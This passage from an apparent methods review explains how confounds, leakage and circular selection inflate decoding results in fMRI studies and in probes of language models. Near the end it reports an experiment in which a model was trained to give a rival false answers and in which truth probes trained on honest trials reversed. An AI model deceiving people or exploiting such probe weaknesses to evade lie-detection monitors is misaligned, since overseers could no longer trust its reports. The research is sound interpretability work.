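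Performance can improve after a correction without any leakage. In the earlier example, the confound hid most of the difference between the labels, so subtracting it would legitimately make decoding easier. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after sex, age and education were removed, and attributes the improvement to leakage. A small improvement could equally come from removing noise, so the shuffled analysis is the more informative check. Even that check can miss leakage that depends on the original relation between feature and confound, as it did in one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues.

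fMRI decoding is less exposed than these examples suggest, since it mostly uses linear classifiers on continuous voxel values. The risk is greater when researchers combine confound regression with flexible methods and thousands of features.

### Running the same analysis on the confound

Görgen and colleagues argue that researchers cannot foresee all such interactions, and should test the whole procedure instead. In their "same analysis approach", the researcher keeps the labels, the cross-validation and the statistical test of the main analysis and replaces the brain data with something else:

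- Variables from the design, such as trial order. The condition label should give perfect decoding, and everything that the design is supposed to control should give chance.
- Other measurements, such as reaction times or eye positions. Success means that a brain signal following that measurement could have produced the main result.
- Simulated noise. Over many repetitions, a test at the 5% level should be significant about 5% of the time.

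In the four-run example, decoding from run number gives 50%, as it should, but decoding from trial order gives 0%, so the researcher can find the fault before scanning anyone. This check works only if it uses the same analysis as the brain data. If reaction times also depend only on trial order, a t-test on them finds no difference between the conditions, and the researcher would wrongly rule them out as a confound. The cross-validated classifier, however, scores 0% on the reaction times, just as it does on the brain data.

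Görgen and colleagues also used the approach to find a fault in a real analysis. Seventeen people pressed a button with the left or right index finger, and each run provided one pattern averaged over 12 left presses and one averaged over 3 right presses. A linear classifier could distinguish the two across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press, too early for the BOLD signal to have responded. When the team ran the same analysis on random numbers 10,000 times, 33% of the group results were significant instead of the expected 5%.

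The unequal numbers of presses caused this result. Averaging more trials reduces the noise without changing the expected value, so the averages of three presses were twice as variable as the averages of twelve. A difference in variability can be enough for a linear classifier, although researchers often assume it needs a difference in expected values. The classifier's threshold lies halfway between the two training averages. The noisier condition's training average is usually further from the true value, so the threshold usually shifts toward it. If the threshold is 0.2 single-trial standard deviations above the true value that both conditions share, about 76% of the twelve-press averages fall below it and 36% of the three-press averages fall above it, which gives an accuracy of 56%.

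Using equal numbers of presses reduced the false-positive rate to 5.4%. The early decoding largely disappeared, and from four to six seconds after the press, the remaining effects were in motor and sensory areas. Scanning more people would not have solved the problem. The bias was present in everyone, so a larger sample would only have made it more statistically significant.

The approach can also check whether a correction has worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares regression with two ways of balancing the groups. For each method, it tests whether the brain data predict drinking, sex and recruitment site, and whether sex and site on their own predict drinking. If site still predicts drinking after balancing, the balancing has failed.

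If the classifier succeeds on reaction times, Görgen and colleagues suggest checking whether reaction times affect the brain result by correlating, across participants, the classifier's accuracy on reaction times with its accuracy on brain data. Researchers can do this separately for each brain region, since a confound may affect only some of them. A positive correlation is evidence of a confound, but a confound may be present even without one. Görgen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss problems and does not itself correct the ones it finds.

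### What a correction cannot decide

None of these methods can remove an unmeasured confound, and they only partly remove a poorly measured one. Suppose a voxel responds to difficulty, and reaction time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. If $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in reaction time that reflects difficulty, regression removes only that share of the difference between the conditions. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a difference of one noise standard deviation shrinks to about 0.4, and the best possible accuracy falls from 69% to 58%. A researcher could then report that rule decoding survived a correction for difficulty, even though difficulty was its only source.

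Correction can also remove too much. For example, if a rule code itself slows responses, correcting for response time can remove some of the rule signal. Snoek and colleagues point out that whether to remove the signal shared by label and confound depends on the question. Someone decoding schizophrenia from brain scans may want to remove the effects of substance abuse, which is more common among people with schizophrenia, while someone studying substance abuse may want to remove the effects of schizophrenia, so both would treat the shared signal as contamination.

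More scans of the same kind would measure this signal more precisely but wouldn't show which of the two explanations accounts for it. Researchers need conditions in which the explanations predict different results. Roth, Heeger and Merriam created such conditions by changing the window around a grating.

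## Dependence between training and test data

Even without a confound, a classifier can beat chance if the noise in the training trials carries information about the noise in the test trials, as it often does in fMRI.

### Neighbouring images in a run

Two fMRI images taken a few seconds apart resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. The scanner's baseline drifts slowly, participants settle down or get tired, and the BOLD response to one event is still fading when the next begins.

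This resemblance helps a classifier when neighbouring images also tend to share a label, as they do in a block design. Suppose a run alternates between four blocks of A and four of B, with eight images per block, and none of the 100 voxels responds to either condition. Drift gives every voxel a random offset in each block, with a standard deviation half that of the noise in a single image. A researcher trains a classifier on seven images from each block and tests it on the eighth. The classifier assigns each test image to the condition with the closer average training pattern, and it is right about 90% of the time. It succeeds because each test image shares its drift offset with seven training images that carry the correct label.

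Holding out whole runs solves this problem. The offsets in one run are unrelated to those in another, so accuracy in the example falls to 50%.

In rapid designs, the responses to successive trials also overlap, so researchers have to separate them statistically. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* describes a common solution, which is to fit a separate model for each trial, with one term for that trial and one for all the others together. This gives more stable estimates than a single model with a term for every trial. However, the shared term assumes that all the other trials produce equally large responses. If the preceding trial produced an unusually large response, some of the excess ends up in the estimate for the current trial.

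If trials come in the same order in every run, a classifier can use this remainder to tell A from B, even in a held-out run. Suppose a picture that evokes a strong response always precedes A, and a blank screen always precedes B. If the remainder raises each of 100 voxels by 0.2 standard deviations in A, and the noise is independent across voxels, an ideal classifier gets 84% correct (Φ(0.2 × √100/2)). Holding out a run doesn't lower this accuracy, because the same picture precedes A in that run too. *The impact of study design on pattern estimation* (Mumford, Davis and Poldrack, 2014) examined how the order and spacing of trials and the method of estimating each pattern together affect the rate of false positives. The usual precaution is to draw a new random order for every run.

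### Predicting a free choice

Researchers cannot randomize the order when the participants choose it. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters changed on a screen twice a second, and participants reported which letter was showing when they decided. A classifier predicted the button with about 60% accuracy from patterns in frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. These patterns appeared about seven seconds before the reported decision. Because the BOLD signal lags behind neural activity, the researchers concluded that the brain encoded the outcome up to 10 seconds before the person was aware of it. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode and colleagues repeated the task with a stronger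 scanner and reported accuracy of up to 57%.

People are poor at behaving randomly and usually switch between two options too often. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?*, gave the button task to 20 students without scanning them, and trained a classifier to predict each press from the previous one. Soon's group had kept only the 12 of 36 people whose choices were most evenly balanced. When Lages and Jaworska applied the same criterion, the classifier was 61.6% accurate for the 12 students who met it. For 19 of the 20 students, accuracy was 55.4%, not significantly above chance. In a second task, where 11 people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, accuracy was 64.1%.

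If activity from the last press lingers, a classifier could use it to predict the next one. Soon's group selected equal numbers of left and right presses for the analysis, but this does not prevent the problem. If a participant tends to alternate, most of the selected presses will still follow a press of the other button.

The original group checked its own records in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013). The previous choice predicted the next with 64% accuracy in the button experiment and 62% in a later one on adding and subtracting. In the button experiment, 11 of the 12 people switched more often than they repeated. The group still described the choices as approximately random, because their entropy rate was 0.94 bits per choice, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. But entropy drops only slightly when choices are moderately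 predictable. A sequence that switches 65% of the time still has an entropy rate of about 0.93 bits.

Similar accuracies don't show that the brain classifier used the previous choice, and Lages and Jaworska said their results were not enough to dismiss the original finding. The brain classifier's accuracy came from patterns averaged over several trials, so it isn't directly comparable with the accuracy of predicting single presses. It also increased with time since the previous press, whereas a fading trace of that press should be strongest just after it. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, replied that people might recall their last choice just before making the next, which would produce the observed timing.

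There is a more direct test. Let $\mu$ be the difference in lingering activity between trials that follow a left press and trials that follow a right press, and let $s$ be the probability of switching. If the analysis sorts trials by the current press instead, the difference shrinks to

$$(2s-1)\,\mu.$$

The switching rate in the button experiment was $s = 0.647$, which gives 0.29$\mu$. So if lingering activity were the whole explanation, a classifier should decode the previous choice far better than the upcoming one. An ideal classifier that reached 60% accuracy on the upcoming choice would reach about 80% on the previous one.

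*Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld et al., 2014) ran this test by shifting the labels by one trial. Decoding the previous choice failed in both experiments, and accuracy was significantly higher for the upcoming choice. These results make a lingering or recalled trace of the last press a very unlikely explanation, since even a weak trace should have been easier to find with the shifted labels.

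Past choices may still have an influence. Someone who has just pressed left may already lean toward right and keep leaning that way until the urge comes. The classifier would then decode a real early intention, but one the person may have been partly aware of, despite the instruction not to plan ahead. Lages and colleagues recommend separately analysing the trials that follow left and right presses, which would hold the previous choice constant and show how much of the prediction remains.

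Electrical recordings give less support for early prediction. Jeay Bizot (2023) reports that preparatory activity began a second or more before spontaneous button presses, but a classifier could not predict the choice until very close to the movement. Electrodes and scanners detect different signals, so this doesn't refute the fMRI result.

### Choosing voxels with the answers in hand

The whole brain contains far more voxels than a classifier can use well, so researchers usually select a subset first. Selection leakage occurs when they select voxels using all the data, including the trials they will later use to test the classifier. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists in 2009 about such circular analysis, often called "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as recycling the same data, first to choose what to test and then to test it.

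Dependence between training and test data can produce high accuracy from pure noise. Suppose a simulated experiment has 20 trials of A, 20 of B and 1,000 voxels containing only independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between a voxel's average for A and its average for B has a standard error of √(2/20) ≈ 0.32. The ten voxels with the largest differences, in either direction, will average about 2.9 standard errors from zero, or 0.91 standard deviations of the single-trial noise.

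If the researcher now runs cross-validation on those ten voxels, the difference appears in the test trials as well as the training trials, because the selection required it to be present in all the trials taken together. The classifier performs almost as if the difference were real:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.91\sqrt{10}}{2}\right)\approx 92\%.$$

The more voxels there are to choose from, the worse it gets.

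| Voxels to choose from | Voxels kept | Expected accuracy, selection on all trials | Expected accuracy, selection on training trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 85% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 92% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 96% | 50% |

If voxels are selected using data from all runs, holding out whole runs for testing does not prevent dependence between training and test data, because the test data influenced the selection. Repeating the selection in every fold using only the training data solves this problem, as Haynes and Rees did when they ranked V1 voxels in 2005.

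The same thing happens when researchers try several versions of an analysis and report the most accurate one. Each version is then a candidate, like a voxel in the example, and the researchers use the test data to choose among them. This is harder to spot because the code for the final version may contain no error.

### The classifier of suicidal thoughts

In 2017, Marcel Just and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a classifier could identify young adults with suicidal thoughts from fMRI patterns evoked by words such as "death" and "trouble". They scanned 79 people and based the main analysis on 34, half of whom had suicidal thoughts. They trained the classifier on 33 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each person. It classified 31 of the 34 correctly (91%).

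According to Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place* (2023), the journal's reviewers objected that the main analysis left out more than half the participants, and one asked for a replication in new people. The editor rejected the paper in July 2017 but published it in October without data from new participants. The published version did include a test on 21 people with suicidal thoughts whom the main analysis had excluded, and it reported an accuracy of 87%.

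Dukart, Weis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry*, pointed out that this extra test omitted the 24 excluded controls, so it couldn't show how the classifier would treat equally noisy scans from people without suicidal thoughts. They also reran the published code with different settings, such as the minimum size of a cluster of voxels. For all six settings they examined, the published value gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often lowered it substantially. This could easily happen by luck for one setting, but the fact that it happened for all six suggests that someone chose the values based on the accuracy they gave.

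Timothy Verstynen and Konrad Kording found a more specific problem. Verstynen had picked the paper as an example for a data science course and noticed that it described its feature selection inconsistently. The description suggested that information from the held-out person was reaching the classifier, according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023). Kording spent a month with the code and could not reproduce the result. They sent their critique to the journal in the summer of 2020, and the journal published it in April 2023 along with a retraction.

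Just, Pan and colleagues explain in their *Retraction Note* (2023) that selection leakage led their stepwise method to overestimate the accuracy, because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". The final classifier used six of 30 words. There are 593,775 such combinations, so a search through even a tiny fraction of them can find one that happens to separate 34 people. The small sample alone would not explain the result, because 31 correct out of 34 would be almost five standard errors above chance if each prediction were an independent guess.

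After the retraction, Just maintained that the main effect was real. The larger study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026), gives that some support. It included 89 people with suicidal thoughts and 65 without. *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026) puts its accuracy at about 57 to 61%. Only the words related to suicide distinguished the groups.

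That is far below 91%. It may also be closer to chance than it looks, because labelling all 154 people suicidal would give 58% accuracy. The figures are evidence of an effect only if the scoring weighted the two groups equally. The researchers again excluded many participants, 77 this time, because their minds had wandered during the task. Dolan notes that the accuracy is too low for diagnosis.

### How much different kinds of leakage matter

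Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, deliberately introduced errors to measure their effect. They predicted three characteristics of young people from functional connectivity, which describes how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. The model selected the 5% most relevant connections and combined them in a linear regression. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values in one data set of several hundred people, and how much each error changed it.

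| | Attention problems | Matrix reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Connections selected using all participants | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives in both training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Covariates regressed out of all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Selection leakage made a prediction that did not work look good enough for many researchers to publish. It made little difference to the prediction of age, because the best connections carry a strong real signal and chance correlations can add little. Leakage is most dangerous where the true effect is weakest, so a surprisingly good result on a hard problem deserves the most suspicion. The drop in the last row is the bias Snoek and colleagues found when they regressed out a confound before cross-validation.

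If a participant is duplicated across the training and test data, the classifier has already seen the test case and its label. This is an extreme form of the dependence between neighbouring images in a run. Relatives are much less alike than duplicates, and even in a sample made up entirely of twins, splitting pairs between training and test data raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.04.

These are averages over many repetitions, and the error in a single small study can be much larger. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew samples of 100 people from the largest data set, ignoring family relationships changed the correlation for matrix reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25. With samples of 400, the change ranged from −0.12 to +0.13.

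Leakage also changed which connections the model relied on. The weights after leaky selection correlated with the correct weights at only 0.39 to 0.72, depending on the data set and the characteristic. A researcher who used the leaky weights to identify the brain networks that matter for attention could therefore be wrong about the networks as well as the accuracy.

Blind competitions, in which the organizers withhold the test labels, provide a check on reported accuracy that doesn't require finding the error. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* reviews attempts to identify autism from resting scans. In a blind challenge, the best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 at a site added later. Some published studies report accuracies of 95 to 100%. The paper attributes the gap to evaluation rather than biology.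 That is probably right for the most extreme figures, but those studies also used questionnaires, which may ask about the same behaviour clinicians use to make the diagnosis. Reported AUCs for recent models that use only scans are 0.70 to 0.80, roughly the same as in the challenge.

### Reconstructed pictures

Some decoders now produce a picture of what the person was looking at instead of choosing between labels. These pictures can look very realistic, but *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano et al., 2024) argues that much of this success comes from test pictures that resemble the training pictures and from image generators that fill in the rest.

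The methods first use a regression to translate the voxel pattern into latent features, a list of numbers that describe an image in a form an AI model can use. A generator then turns these features into a picture. Shirakawa and colleagues examined two methods whose features came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and whose generators were diffusion models, which produce realistic images from text descriptions. Both methods had performed well on the Natural Scenes Dataset, the scans that Roth, Kay and Merriam used to study orientation.

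When the researchers plotted the CLIP text features of the dataset's photographs, they found about 40 clusters, each of which they could describe with one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs and often had similar layouts.

The clusters limit what the regression can produce. Let $x$ be a new voxel pattern, $X$ the table of training patterns and $y_i$ the features of training picture $i$. Ridge regression, the usual method, predicts

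$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,y_i,\qquad m = X(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}x,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method shrinks its weights. Whatever the brain activity, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training pictures' features. If every picture in cluster $k$ has features close to the cluster's centre $c_k$, this becomes approximately

$$\hat y\approx\sum_{k=1}^{40} M_k\,c_k,$$

where $M_k$ is the total weight on that cluster. The brain activity then sets only 40 numbers, one for each kind of picture seen in training. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. It is a problem of the training set more than of regression, and in their simulations prediction of new kinds of picture improved as the training data covered more clusters.

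They tested the effect of this dependence by removing one cluster at a time from the training data. When the training data had no skiing pictures, for example, the features predicted for a skiing picture tended to fall in other clusters. The decoder's accuracy at identifying the correct cluster was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing. A control decoder trained on equally few pictures, but with all the clusters present, did much better.

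The two methods also did poorly on a second dataset, in which the training and test pictures came from separate categories. The methods produced realistic pictures of the wrong things, even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape. An older method from Kamitani's laboratory, which uses features from an image-recognition network, gave less realistic but more faithful results on both datasets. The second dataset had only 1,200 training pictures, compared with 8,859 for one person in the first, which may explain part of the decline. It can't explain the failures in the cluster test, where the amount of training data was the same.

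The test photographs were new, so none of this is strictly leakage. The score on them is a fair estimate of how well the method would do on other photographs from the same 40 clusters, but it is misleading as evidence that the method can reconstruct whatever a person sees.

One of the two methods did leak test data at its last step. Its developers generated five pictures for each test photograph, compared them with the photograph, and displayed the most similar one. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test photographs, which destroyed the relation between brain activity and photograph, and still obtained convincing examples by choosing the best of five. As a rough calculation, if each generated picture fell at random into one of 40 equally common clusters, the chance that at least one of five matched the photograph's cluster would be 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%.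 A test set of 500 photographs would then supply about 60 matches, enough to fill a figure. The developers of the other method did not select pictures this way, and the group that did chose its examples at random in a later report.

A common way to score reconstructions is to check whether the output resembles the true picture more than it resembles another test picture. A decoder that identified only which of 40 equally common clusters the picture belonged to would pass this test about 99% of the time, since the other picture usually comes from a different cluster. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed the picture's cluster from training, even decoders that got the cluster wrong often scored above 50%. A wrong answer can still be close enough to pass, since a picture of surfing resembles a picture of skiing more than it resembles a picture of pizza.

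*Phantom Evidence* (2026) judges scores by how much they should change our minds about whether a reconstruction is genuine. Diffusion models make genuine and spurious reconstructions look equally realistic, so realism is not evidence either way. If the score is instead whether the output identifies the right picture among 100, the paper's illustrative success rates are 90% for a genuine reconstruction and 1% for a spurious one, so a success would favour the genuine explanation by 90 to 1.

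The 1% figure holds only if the decoder cannot use category to tell the candidates apart. If the 100 pictures were spread evenly over 40 clusters, a decoder that knew only the cluster would have to guess among two or three pictures and would be right about 40% of the time. A success would then favour genuine reconstruction over classification by only about 2 to 1. To show that they have recovered more than the category, researchers need to test the decoder on candidates from the same category, such as different pictures of giraffes.

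The problem is likely to be worse for imagined pictures, which evoke weaker activity than viewed ones. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, describes how the output approaches the generator's typical picture for a category as brain activity contributes less. The picture looks just as polished, so the change isn't visible. The review recommends a null-signal control, which runs the same pipeline on input without information about the image, such as shuffled data. For a fair comparison, researchers should generate as many pictures from the shuffled data as from the real data and select among them by the same rule.

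## Probes that succeed for the wrong reason in neural networks

Researchers also decode from artificial neural networks, and their results have the same ambiguity. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers. At each layer, every token has a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a classifier or regression trained on these activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true. Training the probe leaves the network unchanged. Most probes are linear, so they compute the same kind of weighted sum as an fMRI classifier, with activations in place of voxels.

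Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace probing to neuroscience and list Kamitani and Tong's orientation decoder among its early examples. They also describe a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently flexible decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not mean the retina recognizes objects. Similarly, if each layer of a network depends only on the layer before it, a flexible probe could decode from the first layer anything it can decode from the last.

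A linear probe avoids part of this problem because it tests whether a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict the label. Researchers usually justify this choice, as in neuroscience, by arguing that a later stage could compute the same sum. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps between the layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe only roughly approximates what the next layer does. Like an fMRI classifier, it can also use any difference in the activations between the labels.

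### Random labels and shared words

Early probing studies mostly concerned grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorize them word by word. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

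| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear probe by only 0.1 percentage points on part-of-speech tagging but by more than 20 on the random labels. It can memorize so much that its tagging accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo organizes grammar.

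A probe that memorizes word labels also works on new sentences because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Keeping whole sentences separate does not remove this overlap, because different sentences share words. The analogous problem in fMRI is dependence between training and test data.

Memorization can also affect which layer appears to represent grammar best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it could identify words more easily from that layer.

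*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticized the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. If the activations already identify each word, they contain much of the information the probe needs to predict the word's random label. Low selectivity can therefore come from the activations as well as the probe. In the paper's experiments, one probing method would have ranked as the least selective, although another test had indicated the opposite.

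### Properties that the task did not need

A probe can also recover a property that the network had no reason to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of this network still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a probe of a network trained on the same number of ordinary sentences and 50% for guessing. The words that indicate tense differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorizing them could not explain the result.

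Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, which the researchers took from a model trained earlier on other text. When they started from random embeddings instead, accuracy in a comparable network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Someone who probed only the finished network could have credited its training task with information that the embeddings already contained.

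A further experiment used an artificial task with strings of letters, in which the answer depended only on the first letter of each string. The letter "c", which was irrelevant to the task, was inserted at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect its presence well above chance, though networks with fewer units retained less of this information. A network with spare capacity can therefore retain a property without using it, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property.

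### Random networks as a null model

Running the same probe on untrained networks shows more directly what training contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to predict the emotional content because it did not correct for the large number of voxels tested.

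To apply the test to a probe, a researcher replaces the network's weights with random ones, trains a new probe on the resulting activations, and repeats this $B$ times. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ its accuracy on the $b$-th random network, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\{T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The sum is the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The result is significant at the 5% level if at most four random networks do this well.

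The paper first tests sentiment in BERT, a language model from 2018. The probe received the average activations for each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and predicted whether the review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random networks.

A probe can decode information from a random network because the network still preserves information about its input. The network gives each word an arbitrary but distinctive list of numbers, so the average over a sentence depends on which words occurred. If "awful" is more common in negative reviews, the probe can learn to recognize that word's contribution to the average. Similarly, Carlson's simulated voxels supported orientation decoding without preferring any orientation.

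Beating 50% was poor evidence that BERT had computed sentiment, because an untrained network could do that too. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks tended to increase in later layers, and a test with only 1,000 sentences can miss a moderate difference.

For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the differences were much smaller than those measured against a baseline that always chooses the most common label. Testing each layer separately also creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. Because BERT has 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Alternatively, researchers can compare each layer with the best layer of each random network, in which case 100 random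 networks may be enough.

The third experiment tested whether the language model Pythia-160m represents where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that a linear probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations for its name. For the null model, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomized the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last randomized layer. The trained network's final layers exceeded the null by about 25 standard deviations, but the standard deviation here measures how much the random networks differ from each other, which can be very little. The paper describes the trained layers' improvement in $R^2$ over the random ones as slight. The trained layers added something, but much of what the probe used was already in the embeddings.

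A null model with all its weights randomized tests whether training contributed anything, while one that keeps the trained embeddings tests what the later layers contributed. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but this would not test a linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can rotate its weights to match, just as an fMRI classifier can adjust to shuffled voxels.

### Truth and negation

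Probes for truth have attracted particular interest because a reliable one could reveal when a model gives a false answer despite having the correct information. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and inventions, then tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with the language model LLaMA 30B. Accuracy was between 69% and 88% on six subjects and about 97% on a seventh, capital cities. Leaving out a whole subject had not fully separated the training and test items, because the statements about capitals overlapped substantially with those about cities in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann say this overlap explains some of the accuracy on capitals.

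They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range across three layers.

| Training data | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on other subjects | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
| All affirmative statements, plus negations from the other subject | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

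An accuracy of 37% on balanced data is below the 50% expected by chance, which means the errors were systematic. The probes may have learned how well the words in a statement fit together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit together whether or not the sentence contains "doesn't". A probe that ignored negation completely would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so 82% accuracy would become 18%. The actual 37% lies between 18% and chance, which suggests the probes followed a mixture of properties.

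As with the fMRI classifier that Roth, Heeger and Merriam trained on rings and tested on spokes, another property agreed with the label during training and reversed in the test. Suppose that truth adds a vector $u$ to the activations for true statements and subtracts it for false ones, and that a second property does the same with a vector $v$. If the two properties always agree in training, the average activations for true and false statements differ by $2(u+v)$, and a simple probe uses this difference as its weights. If they always disagree in the test data, the averages differ by $2(u-v)$. The probe's score for true statements then exceeds its score for false ones by

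$$2(u+v)\cdot 2(u-v)=4\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\right).$$

If the second property has the larger effect on the activations, this is negative and the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. The activations still contain information about truth, and a probe trained on both kinds of data could find it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports a probe whose predictions were almost completely reversed on a new kind of trial. The prompt gave a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and training rewarded the model for reporting it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, Gemma-2-9B gave a false answer on every rival trial tested. A probe trained on ally trials to predict the true value had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials. On ally trials, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could have learned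 either one. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000, which means the true value could still be decoded and the first probe's reversal was not evidence that the model had learned to hide it.

That second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not measure how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Because the prompt stated the secret value, the probe may have found only a retained copy of the input. Even with these limitations, a score near zero did not mean the information was gone. The reversal also doesn't always happen. When two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, probes trained on ally trials still reached AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97 on rival trials.

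### Prompt wording

Some researchers have tried to find truth without using labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, starts with a yes-or-no question and adds each answer in turn. If $x^+$ is the version with "yes" and $x^-$ the version with "no", the method looks for a probe $p$ that makes the following quantity small:

$$\left[p(x^+)-\bigl(1-p(x^-)\bigr)\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2.$$

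The first term requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one, and the second penalizes the probe for giving both a probability of one half. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the question. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others. Setting $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$ makes both terms of the loss zero, even if $h$ depends only on whether the question has an even number of words. The proof does not show which property a probe will find in practice, so they tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods had separated positive from negative reviews well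 without the added words, but with them accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes perfectly distinguished prompts containing "Banana" from those containing "Shed".

They got a similar result when they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompt. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They note that the probes may have detected only whether the word at the end of the prompt, "positive" or "negative", matched the one in her opinion.

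These methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Orientation decoding has a similar weakness, since a broad radial preference can provide the signal whether or not columns do. A supervised probe worked well in all of these experiments. Labels help when the competing feature is unrelated to them, as Alice's opinion was, but not when it always agrees with them.

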